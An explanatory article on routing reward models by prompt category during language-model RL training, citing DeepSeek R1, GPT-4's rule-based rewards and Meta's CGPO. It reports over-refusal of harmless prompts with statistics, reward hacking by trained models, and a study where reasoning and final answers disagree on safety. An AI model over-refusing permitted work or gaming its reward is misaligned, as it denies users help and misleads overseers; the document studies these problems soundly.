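# Routing reward sources by prompt category during language model training

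## What is reward routing, and why would one reward not serve every prompt?

Reward routing means scoring a language model's answers with different reward sources for different categories of prompt during reinforcement learning. A reward source is anything that scores answers during training, such as a learned model, a safety classifier, a fixed rule, or another language model acting as judge. Developers sort the training prompts into categories, for instance harmful and benign. A request for bomb-making instructions goes to a source that rewards refusing, and a request for a packing list goes to one that rewards a useful answer. Developers want the same model to do both, but a score that teaches one behaviour tends to damage the other.

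### Training on scores

A language model first learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes the standard method. The developer first fine-tunes the model on example conversations until it reliably answers, then trains it with repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the training program draws a prompt, the model writes several answers, a reward source scores each answer numerically, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

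During this loop, the model receives only a score, not a correct answer, so a flaw in the scoring can become a flaw in the model. Researchers call it reward hacking when the scores go up while the answers get worse. The Chinese lab DeepSeek (2025) used learned reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage of its R1 model, because it had found that longer exposure could cause reward hacking.

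For a maths problem, the reward source can be a program that checks the final answer. No program can check whether advice about a difficult email is good, so for requests like that developers train a reward model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, label which is better, and fit a model that outputs one number per answer. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer a beats answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and a 3 from one reward model need not match a 3 from another. A pipeline with several reward models may therefore have to rescale their scores.

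DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1 on different kinds of data. For helpfulness, it had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order assigned at random. It averaged the four verdicts, discarded pairs with close results, and trained on the remaining 66,000. For safety, it took 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, labelled each answer safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained a model to classify answers individually. A judge doesn't need this training, because the developer gives an existing language model scoring instructions along with the prompt and the answer.

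To turn scores into updates, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt (16 of them in R1's training), and each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second model, called the critic, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a good deal of computing. GRPO therefore compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

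### Refusal and over-refusal

A harmful prompt is a request for something that the developer's content policy forbids, and developers usually want the model to refuse it. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the policy allows. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program but contains the words "how to kill a python". *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) pairs a question about shooting someone with one about where to shoot a good photo. Models still often confuse such pairs, and more safety training can make this worse, because raising the refusal rate on harmful prompts may also raise it on prompts that only sound harmful.

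A model can get a good safety score by refusing nearly everything that sounds risky. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, chosen because widely used models refuse them. A model hardened with a defence called LAT refused 99% of them, while the paper's own method left most of them answerable. The two methods had done about equally well on a standard test of resistance to attack.

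In early runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only a safety reward and only harmful prompts. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. A safety reward alone allows this because many useless answers are safe. If asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a model can apologize, return nothing or remark that cocktails are sweet, and a safety classifier will pass all three. A helpfulness reward alone has the opposite problem, since it favors giving a bomb recipe to someone who asks for one.

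### Blending and routing

So a developer needs both rewards, and there are two simple ways to use them. A blend adds them up on every prompt, with fixed weights:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward sources. Routing picks one source by category:

r(x, y) = rₖ(x, y), where k is the category of prompt x

The training of DeepSeek's R1 is a clear example of reward routing. Maths, coding and logic problems get rule-based checks. Each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, which determines the reward its answers get. The reward source also determines which part of the answer is scored. The helpfulness reward model evaluates only the final summary, while the safety reward model evaluates the reasoning as well.

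There is a case for having the reward check a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Gemma4-8B and checked whether its reasoning and its final answer agreed on safety. The two disagreed in about 6% of cases, and in 37% when an attacker had supplied the opening of the reasoning. The researchers think the likely cause is training that rewards only the final answer.

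The reward for a category can itself be a blend. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores on harmless prompts, one from a general reward model that favours helpful answers and one from a language-model judge that checks for refusals. Routing can then be seen as a blend whose weights depend on the category, with plain routing as the case where one source gets all the weight.

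In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) at Meta argue against combining rewards with fixed weights. They point out that a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit safe prompts but still produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They also argue that blending inevitably limits progress on both kinds of prompt, because each is trained partly toward the other's goal. Their pipeline instead gives each task its own reward model and judges.

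### A worked example

Suppose a helpfulness reward gives 1 for complying with any prompt and 0 for refusing, while a safety reward gives 0 for complying with a harmful prompt and 1 otherwise. If the combined reward puts a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, complying with a harmful prompt earns 0.9 and refusing earns 0.1, so training would push the model to comply.

Those weights are a bad choice, though, and a single blended reward can get both prompts right with better ones. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, refusing beats complying by 0.6 to 0.4 on the harmful prompt, and complying beats refusing by 1.0 to 0.6 on the benign prompt.

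Now suppose the safety scorer wrongly gives complying with the benign prompt about killing a python process 0.2 instead of 1 because of the prompt's wording. The blended reward is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 for complying and 0.60 for refusing. If a label marks the prompt as benign and sends it to the helpfulness reward, complying gets 1 and refusing gets 0.

| Prompt | Reward | Comply | Refuse | Training favours |
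|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Blend, 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | complying |
| Benign | Blend, 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | complying |
| Harmful | Blend, 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | refusing |
| Benign | Blend, 0.4 / 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | complying |
| Benign, misjudged | Blend, 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | refusing |
| Benign, misjudged | Routed to helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.00 | complying |

Even a gap of 0.08 can do harm because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. If half the answers in a group refuse and half comply, the refusals get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0.

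Changing the weights can fix the blended reward only if the safety scorer gives some credit for complying with the benign prompt. If safety has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, refusing wins on the harmful prompt when w is above 0.5. Complying wins on the benign prompt when (1 − w) + ws > w, or w < 1/(2 − s), where s is the safety score for complying with that prompt. With an accurate scorer (s = 1), any weight between 0.5 and 1 handles both prompts. At s = 0.2, only weights between 0.5 and about 0.56 do. At s = 0, no fixed weight works, because complying gets the same safety score on both prompts.

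The word "inevitably" looks too strong, at least for a choice as simple as comply or refuse. Xu and colleagues are writing about gains over a whole training run, which a few invented numbers can't confirm or rule out. The blend fails here because of the scorer's error, and routing helps only because the label "benign" corrects it. If the label had come from the same scorer, the prompt would have gone to the safety reward, and refusing would have scored 1 against 0.2 for complying, a worse result than the blend's. Routing helps when the category carries information that the reward models lack.

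Scoring each prompt with only one reward also discards information. If only a safety reward scores a harmful prompt, an empty response can earn the same score as a considerate refusal that directs the user to something useful. If only a helpfulness reward scores a benign prompt, nothing penalizes offensive content that the model adds unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* warns that a model that refuses harmful requests may still give stereotyped or discriminatory answers to ordinary ones. A helpfulness reward doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal either. Xu and colleagues note that reward models sometimes give high scores to refusals of harmless requests, which is a good reason to use a refusal judge alongside the reward model on harmless prompts.

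Kim and colleagues scored harmful prompts with the same general reward model that they used for harmless ones, and got nearly the same trade-off between safety and willingness to answer as with separate rewards. Separate rewards mainly gave them a wider range of settings to choose from, including safer ones.

### The GPT-4 precedent

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) contains an early and influential description of rewards that depend on the kind of prompt. After ordinary training on human preferences, the model answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. An early version outlined how to build a bomb. An early version also declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, saying that it could not help anyone obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI thought that such faults could arise when the people who rated answers had received incomplete instructions.

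Its remedy was a set of rule-based reward models. Each was GPT-4 itself, working as a classifier from written instructions with no extra training. It took the answer, a human-written rubric and optionally the prompt, and assigned the answer to one of several classes. The report gives an example with four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as evasive or rambling), an answer with forbidden content, and a safe answer that doesn't refuse. Rubrics could be much more detailed. One in the system card has eighteen options, and its first, the bare refusal, allows an apology and a statement of inability but no reasons, no mention of policy and no use of the word "we".

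The reward depended on the prompt as well as the class. OpenAI rewarded refusals on prompts it knew to request harmful content, and rewarded not refusing on prompts it knew to be safe. The same apologetic refusal could therefore raise the reward on one prompt and lower it on another.

OpenAI got that knowledge partly by sorting prompts into content categories with its moderation classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers. It also created some of the hardest cases by having its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that stayed as close as possible to the originals. If the rewrite succeeded, the label on such a prompt is reliable however alarming the wording, because it comes from how the prompt was made. The misled scorer in the example lacked this kind of information.

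GPT-4's training only partly routed its rewards. OpenAI added the rule-based score to the ordinary reward model's score on a subset of the prompts. It calculated weights large enough to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences and rewrote some of the data from which the model had learned them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) later developed the idea more fully, with a separate set of ranking rules for each type of response.

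OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and that it handled sensitive requests, such as medical questions, in line with policy 29% more often. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures can't show how much the category-dependent reward contributed. GPT-4 did eventually answer the cigarette question, with a list of places to look and warnings about smoking at the top and bottom.

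## How are training prompts sorted into categories?

A router picks a reward source based on the prompt's category, and published schemes define these categories differently. Some sort prompts by hazard, the subject of the possible harm, such as weapons or self-harm. Some sort by response type, meaning what a good answer would do, such as comply or refuse. Others sort by adversarial form, meaning whether the user asks plainly or words the request to get past the model's safety training.

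A prompt's hazard, form and response type are separate labels, though people often confuse them, and knowing one doesn't determine the other two. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a retired burglar teaches his grandson, step by step, to open a particular brand of lock. The hazard is nonviolent crime. The form is adversarial if the story is a pretext for getting the instructions, and plain if the user is writing a novel. The response type depends on how much working detail the content policy allows in fiction.

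### Sorting by hazard

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, sets out 12 hazards in *AILuminate* (2025). Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five more are nonphysical: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The remaining two, sexual content and specialized advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), are "contextual", meaning that they are harmless in some products, so a developer can leave them out.

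For an earlier version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the working group spent ten weeks on the categories, interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. It tried to make the categories mutually exclusive, which suits a router because it would otherwise need a rule for prompts that fit two categories. But a prompt filed under one hazard can draw an answer that breaks the rules for another, so MLCommons asks its annotators only whether an answer is unacceptable under any hazard.

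MLCommons also wrote its hazard definitions for judging responses. Each hazard has a description of acceptable and unacceptable responses, and under the guidelines, annotators judge the response and use the prompt only as context. MLCommons groups its test prompts by hazard, but the definitions don't specify which prompts a model should refuse. A developer who wants to use these categories to route training prompts has to add those rules.

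### Sorting by adversarial form

The WildJailbreak dataset, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, crosses adversarial form with harm. It holds about 262,000 prompts with answers, in four groups:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 prompts, such as a request for a list of undercover operatives abroad | 50,050 prompts, such as how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi |
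| Adversarial | 82,728 prompts, such as a fake "memory recovery" project that needs a patient's therapy records | 78,706 prompts, such as a game in coded language that only asks why left-handed people might face bias |

The adversarial benign group contains harmless questions disguised as attacks, which few users would write. To test what the group contributes, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the grid. The model refused 1.6% of adversarial benign test prompts when trained on all four groups, but 54.4% when trained on only the two harmful groups. Every disguised prompt in the harmful-only data was paired with a refusal, so the model probably learned to refuse disguised prompts even when they were harmless.

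A model trained only on the plain groups, without the adversarial prompts, complied with 57.5% of the disguised harmful prompts, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on all four groups. These experiments fine-tuned models on example answers, without reinforcement learning, and the adversarial benign test set had only 250 prompts. The results are good evidence that training data should cover all four groups, but they don't show that each group needs its own reward source. The two harmful groups could well share one.

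### From a taxonomy to a route

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* gives an unusually complete example of how a developer gets from a list of subjects to a choice of reward. A written content policy sorts requests into content areas and into categories within each area, and a written behaviour policy assigns a response type to each category.

There are three response types. "Comply" means answering as helpfully as possible. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologizes and says only that it can't help. A soft refusal is gentler and fits the situation. For self-harm, for example, the model should acknowledge the user's emotional state but decline to describe methods.

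| Content area | Category | Response type |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Classifying, translating, summarizing or educational use | Comply |
| Erotic content | Illegal sexual content | Hard refusal |
| Criminal advice | Classification, news reports, historical summaries | Comply |
| Criminal advice | Requests for instructions for wrongdoing | Hard refusal |
| Hate speech | Classification, historical summaries, quotation in context | Comply |
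| Hate speech | Hateful content | Hard refusal |
| Self-harm | Neutral, discouraging, recovery-related or fictional content | Comply |
| Self-harm | Expressions of desire or intent | Soft refusal |
| Self-harm | Requests for instructions or encouragement | Soft refusal |

Three prompts about self-harm can fall into three different categories. One user asks for a story whose main character dies by suicide. This is fictional content, so the model should comply under the behaviour policy, and training should reward a good story and penalize a refusal. Another user writes that they have been very sad and want to end it all. This is an expression of intent, so the model should give a soft refusal, although "refusal" is a loose word here because the user hasn't asked for anything. A third user asks for a painless method. This prompt falls in a separate category but also calls for a soft refusal,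 in this case of an actual request.

The response type then determines which set of rules ranks the answers. A router that sorted prompts by hazard alone would have used the same rules for all three.

The paper gives no reason for keeping two self-harm categories that both get a soft refusal, but separate categories make the policy easier to change. If OpenAI later wanted to answer users in distress differently from users asking about methods, it could change one row of the behaviour policy without relabelling any prompts. If it had stored only the response type, somebody would have to go through the soft-refusal prompts again and split them. OpenAI describes these policies as simplified examples, so its production versions may differ a good deal.

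### Why include harmless prompts near the line?

Every content area in the table has a category marked "comply", which OpenAI calls a safety boundary category. These categories contain acceptable requests that are close to forbidden ones, such as asking the model to classify a hateful post. The model answers with only a label, which a moderator may need and which adds no new hateful content.

If a developer left these prompts out, every training prompt containing a slur would go to a reward source that favours refusing. The model could earn full reward by refusing every prompt that contains a slur, and nothing in training would distinguish that rule from the intended one.

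In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) formalize the distinction between toxic text and an inadmissible task. They define a function t(x) that is 1 if the text in a prompt is toxic, and a function g(x) that is 1 if the task itself is inadmissible, such as a request to endorse hate. A refusal is correct only when g(x) = 1, regardless of t(x).

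In practice, models confuse a prompt's subject with its task on a large scale. The researchers gave nine models thousands of hateful or offensive posts and asked them to detoxify the text while keeping its meaning. All of these requests have t(x) = 1 and g(x) = 0. The models wrongly refused about 3% to 32% of them, depending on the model and the collection of posts, counting answers that did the job but added a lecture. Mixtral's rate was 3.7% on one collection and 32.5% on another that names far more social groups. Posts aimed at nationalities were overrepresented among the false refusals, at 1.63 times their share of the data. Boundary categories target this kind of mistake, but the study doesn't cover how the models were trained, so it can't show that such categories would have prevented the refusals.

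### Who assigns the label?

The easiest way to categorize a prompt is by the dataset it came from. As described earlier, DeepSeek did this for R1's general queries. Nobody has to read the individual prompts, but this means that a harmful request misplaced in the helpfulness dataset gets the helpfulness reward.

Labels are more reliable when the developer creates prompts to fit a category, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's hardest cases. For WildJailbreak, researchers had GPT-4 write plain harmful prompts in 13 risk categories, along with benign prompts that resembled harmful ones. Language models then disguised the harmful prompts with two to seven tricks taken from real users' attacks, and two filters removed rewrites that had become low-risk or off-topic.

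Prompts from real users don't come with a known category, but a moderation model can label them. OpenAI's researchers trained one for the rule-based rewards work and used it to find and sort about 6,700 conversations. Its labels matched human ones for 85% to 96% of prompts, depending on the response type. Once the model is trained, labeling more prompts takes very little extra work. But it can assign only the categories it has learned, so a new category in the content policy may require new training data.

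A general language model can instead read the category definitions along with the prompt. This takes more computing per label, but the developer can add or change a category by editing text. The method works best when the definitions require little judgment. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, used a committee of language models to assign severity levels. The models only had to identify the regulatory category a substance already belongs to, not estimate how dangerous it is. In the check on these labels, no case was off by two or more levels on the five-level scale.

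There is no official list for sorting prompts by intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) prompted a reasoning model at OpenAI to label each request as benign, dual-use or malicious. They used the labels only to break down their test results. They found that the classifier leaned conservative, marking as malicious some prompts that were arguably dual-use. Intent can be hard to judge in requests such as their example, "Exploit this buffer overflow", which a security student or a criminal might type.

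Human annotators cost the most. To compare rule-based rewards with human data, OpenAI used annotators who had worked under similar instructions for several months. The researchers describe weekly audits to find gaps in those instructions. When the guidelines change, some of that work may have to be redone.

Human annotators also disagree on hard cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) took prompts from an existing safety dataset and kept those to which a classifier gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. For each prompt, annotators wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve and rated the harm on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". After the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, agreement between annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new labels matched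 the dataset's original ones for only 72% of prompts. Most of the disagreement was over adversarial prompts. The researchers chose only prompts that were hard to classify, so these figures would understate agreement across a whole training set.

All of these methods depend on how much of the conversation the labeller sees. The annotators for Ferrao and colleagues worked from a single prompt, and AILuminate tests only one prompt and one answer at a time. OpenAI's 6,700 examples were conversations that ended with a user's message. A labeller who sees only the message "And how long before it works?" can't tell whether it is a harmless question about bread dough or an alarming one about poison. A labeller who reads the whole conversation may mislabel an innocent final message because of an earlier forbidden request. OpenAI's description avoids this problem because the test is whether the conversation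 *ends* with a request for unsafe content. Earlier turns help the labeller interpret the last message, but they don't decide the category by themselves.

### How many categories?

DeepSeek sorts general queries into two categories, safety and helpfulness, each with its own reward model. This is close to the simplest possible routing, since it requires only one easy decision per prompt. It has no category for requests that deserve a partial answer, so training favours partial answers only if one of the two reward models does.

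Yuan and colleagues used three response modes in the fine-tuning stage of their method: a direct answer for harmless requests, a "safe-completion" with high-level guidance when the content is restricted but not forbidden, and a refusal that offers alternatives. These modes classify responses, and the trained model learns to choose among them without a separate router. A developer could use the same three types as categories for routing prompts.

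Finer schemes add behaviours that have little to do with refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) sorts answers into six types: compliance, refusal, safe help, asking for clarification, following the higher-priority instruction when two conflict, and isolating untrusted material, such as a web page containing hidden commands. It deliberately uses more prompt families than answer types, eight in all, because several families can call for the same type of answer. OpenAI's table also has more categories than response types, with nine categories and three response types.

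Definitions diverge as the number of types grows. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) separates full compliance from four refusal strategies, including "partial compliance", which it defines as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't admit that anything is missing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, use the same term for an answer that delivers a recognizable part of what the user wanted, whether or not it admits to leaving something out. A developer who pooled data from both and rewarded partial compliance would be rewarding evasive answers along with honest, limited help.

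Fine categories also run short of examples. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges MLCommons's 12 hazards into seven so that each class keeps enough training data. A merged label no longer shows which of the original hazards applied, but that may not matter for routing. If fraud and theft go to the same reward source, the training program doesn't need to distinguish them. However, OpenAI's policy calls for different refusals for self-harm and violent crime, so merging those two would lose a distinction that matters.

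### Does the hazard settle the response?

OpenAI's table and MLCommons's definitions suggest that a prompt's hazard category doesn't determine whether a model should answer it, so a developer would need a behaviour policy as well as a hazard classifier. All four areas in OpenAI's table contain both requests to accept and requests to turn down. MLCommons's definitions list acceptable answers for all 12 hazards. For example, an answer may describe violent crimes but may not enable or encourage them.

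The two safety datasets differ on how to handle the same request. WildJailbreak gives "Please diagnose my symptoms and tell me if I have a psychotic disorder" as an example of a plain harmful prompt, and it pairs harmful prompts with refusals. AILuminate accepts medical advice if it carries a disclaimer. A label that records only the subject of the request can't capture this difference in content policy.

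SciHazard assigns severity levels based on both the danger of the material and the user's purpose. Prompts with a defensive purpose get the lowest level, L1, however dangerous the material. Questions about foundational knowledge range from L1 for the mildest material to L3 for the most dangerous.

A harmful prompt's hazard category still helps predict how models will respond. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 hazard categories to 16 models. The models declined 95% of the requests about violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialized advice. Refusals about self-harm showed the most empathy, and those about sexual and violent harms were the most explicit. The researchers don't think all of this behavior is right, because about 40% of the self-harm refusals still condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

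OpenAI's behaviour policy similarly separates whether to refuse a request from how to refuse it. The content area determines only the style of refusal, which is soft for self-harm and hard for the other three areas. A router built on this policy needs to know both the content area and whether to refuse, but a hazard classifier identifies only the content area.

A label based on apparent intent can assign opposite rewards to prompts that ask for the same information. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was slightly blunter, although the information would be equally useful to an attacker in both cases.

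OpenAI has since changed its content policy on wrongdoing, and the test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but targeted, actionable help is not. Because the test applies to the answer, a label on the prompt can't determine the result in advance. The prompt still matters, because if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even the general information it would give to anyone else.

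## How does a training pipeline switch reward models by category?

The switch can take a few lines of code. In the documentation for Swift, a library for training language models, each training prompt carries a "task" label. The library passes this label to every reward function along with the model's answers. The maths function scores answers to prompts labelled "math" and returns nothing for the rest, and the coding function does the same for its prompts. The same code would route prompts by safety if the labels were "harmful" and "benign". The trained model gets only the prompt, so it has to learn to recognize the categories without the labels.

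DeepSeek writes the reward for the last stage of R1's training as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

DeepSeek's reward formula sums a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward, but the first two apply to different prompts. The reasoning reward covers the prompts with rule-based checks. The general reward covers the rest, and adds a format score to the score from the safety or helpfulness reward model. The language reward applies to every prompt and is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek kept it although it slightly lowered performance, because it makes the reasoning easier to read.

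DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers, so it learned to rank one answer above another. The preferred and rejected answers were kept at similar lengths overall to stop the model from simply favouring long ones. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on single answers, so it learned to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, but not which of two safe answers is better. Prompts from the safety dataset therefore teach R1 to give safe answers but do little to improve how it refuses.

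### Meta's five tasks

The method that Xu and colleagues at Meta published in September 2024, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), switches more than the reward model. It also changes the judges and the training settings from one category to the next. The researchers divide the prompts into non-overlapping groups, which they call tasks. A developer can assign the groups while collecting the data or have a language model do it from written definitions. Their experiment has five:

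| Task | Training prompts | Reward model | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | UltraChat, LMSys-55k, XSTest, TriviaQA, ARC | Helpfulness | False refusal; factuality (TriviaQA and ARC only) |
| Instruction following | Synthetic prompts with checkable instructions | Helpfulness | Precise instruction following |
| Maths and coding | MATH, GSM8K, Aqua, APPS | Helpfulness | Correct final answer or passing code |
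| Engagement | LMSys-1M | Engagement | None described |
| Harmful intent | Prompts from the safety reward model's training data | Safety | Safety |

Meta also ran the false refusal judge on a second task. It ran a style judge on two tasks, but the paper doesn't explain that judge.

Three reward models cover the five tasks. Chat, instruction following and maths share a helpfulness model. These tasks tend to improve together, so the researchers expected one model to do better than three separate ones. The pipeline switches to a different model only for engagement and harmful intent. The engagement model predicts whether users will like an answer. The safety model has 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the others, and was trained on about 244,000 pairs of answers that human annotators had ranked. When neither answer in a pair met the safety guidelines, the annotators edited the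 better one until it did.

Each judge gives a pass or a fail, and Meta chose the judges to catch known weaknesses of the reward models. A reward model may give a high score to a confident wrong answer to a maths problem, so a program compares the final answer with the correct one. Programs also run unit tests on code and check whether the text follows instructions such as "answer in two paragraphs". Language models handle the judgments that require reading. The training program compares the probabilities that such a judge assigns to the two possible verdict words and takes the more likely one, which removes some of the randomness of having the judge write out a verdict.

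The safety task also uses a judge, Llama Guard 2, because Meta found its safety reward model too inaccurate to use alone. In one of Meta's examples, the prompt asks about little-known things that can kill a person instantly. The reward model gave 0.37 to an answer that went straight to the list and −0.44 to one that opened with a safety warning and stressed how rare the risks are. Meta calls this reward hacking because it considers the second answer better. Many users would disagree, and a different content policy could rank the first answer higher.

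The false refusal judge receives only the answer, not the prompt, so it can detect a refusal but can't determine whether the refusal is justified. In general chat, a refusal counts as false because Meta has routed the prompt to a group that should contain no harmful requests. If a request for bomb-making instructions slipped into that group, the judge would fail the model for refusing it.

### From judges to an update

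In every training step, the program goes through the tasks one at a time. For each task, it draws prompts, has the model write one or more answers to each, runs that task's judges, scores the answers with that task's reward model, and works out a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. It then adds up the gradients:

new parameters = old parameters + α(ρ₁g₁ + ρ₂g₂ + … + ρ₅g₅)

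Here g₁ to g₅ are the gradients for the five tasks, ρ₁ to ρ₅ are fixed weights, and α is the step size.

CGPO's inventors object to fixed weights on rewards, but CGPO does use fixed weights on tasks. Badly chosen weights in a blend of rewards can make complying with a harmful prompt score higher than refusing. Task weights can't cause this, because only the safety sources score a harmful prompt. If the harmful-intent task had only a tenth of the total weight, refusing a bomb-making prompt would still score higher than complying, and the model would just learn to refuse more slowly.

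All five tasks adjust the same parameters. The chat task makes refusals less likely and the safety task makes them more likely. When a new prompt resembles both groups, the task weights help determine which task has more influence on the response. As future work, the researchers suggest finding ways to adapt these weights automatically.

Meta also varies how far training on each task may move the model from its starting point. It sets a looser limit and has the model write more answers per prompt for maths, coding and instruction following than for general chat. This makes sense because unit tests are hard to pass with bad code, while a model that explores freely against an unreliable scorer has more chances to find a bad answer that scores well.

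The researchers tried three ways of turning verdicts and scores into a gradient:

- **CRPG** (calibrated-regularized policy gradient) gives a passing answer its reward model score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and gives 0 to an answer that fails any judge. Answers that score above the batch's average become more likely, and those below it less likely.
- **CRRAFT** (calibrated-regularized reward ranking fine-tuning) discards the answers that fail, picks the highest-scoring one left, and trains the model to imitate it.
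- **CODPO** (constrained online direct preference optimization) pairs the best answer that passes with the worst one that fails, and trains the model to prefer the first.

Take a harmless question about how to kill the lights, and suppose that the model writes three answers. The scores here are invented, and the reward model makes the mistake of liking the refusal best:

| Answer | Score | Judge | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
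|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the switch and the fuse box | 0.6 | Pass | Reward of 0.6 | Imitate | Preferred answer |
| "Use the switch." | 0.4 | Pass | Reward of 0.4 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Refuses | 0.7 | Fail | Reward of 0 | Discard | Rejected answer |

Training with the reward model alone would favour the refusal. All three methods avoid this, but CRRAFT does so only by making the good answer more likely, without directly making the refusal less likely.

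### What happened to safety and refusals?

Meta started from the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. It fine-tuned the model on example answers, then warmed it up with 3,000 steps of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Each reinforcement learning run continued from there for 600 steps. For comparison, Meta also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 600 steps and extended the DPO training to 14,000 steps.

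The violation rate is measured on adversarial prompts written by people and spread evenly over the hazard categories. The false refusal rate is measured on harmless prompts that are likely to trigger a refusal. Meta trained its own classifiers to score both.

| Model | Violation rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| After the DPO warm-up | 0.03 | 0.16 |
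| DPO, 14,000 steps | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| PPO with one reward model | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| CGPO with CRPG | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| CGPO with CODPO | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Xu and colleagues correctly report CRPG's false refusal rate of 0.04 and CODPO's violation rate of 0.01 as the best results on the two measures, but no single model achieved both. CRPG has the highest violation rate in the table, above even the rate before any reinforcement learning, and CODPO refuses harmless requests most often of the variants.

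All three variants used the same prompts, reward models and judges, so the differences in their false refusal rates came from the algorithm that turned scores into updates, along with its settings. The rates ranged from 0.04 to 0.24, a wider spread than the gap between PPO and any of the three. CRPG pushes failed answers down, whereas CRRAFT only discards them, but this can't fully explain CRPG's low rate, because CODPO also learns from failures and refused the most.

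Only CRRAFT did at least as well as PPO on both measures. It matched PPO's false refusal rate and had a violation rate of 0.02, compared with PPO's 0.03. Since Meta rounds to two decimals and gives no margin of error for these rates, the real difference could be tiny.

The comparison with PPO also changes several things at once. The PPO run used no judges and a single reward model, trained on the data for all three of CGPO's reward models. If a CGPO model does better, the cause might be the separate reward models, the judges, the settings for each task or the rescaled scores. The researchers also criticize fixed-weight blends, but neither the PPO run nor any other run tests one.

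They ran one experiment using CRPG without the judges, leaving everything else unchanged, but they report it only for maths and coding. After about 180 steps, the model's coding scores collapsed on tests that give no worked examples in the prompt. PPO had failed in the same way, finishing at 0.002 and 0.006 on two such tests, where CRPG with judges scored 0.63 and 0.76. The PPO model could still program, since it scored 0.62 and 0.66 when the prompt included four examples.

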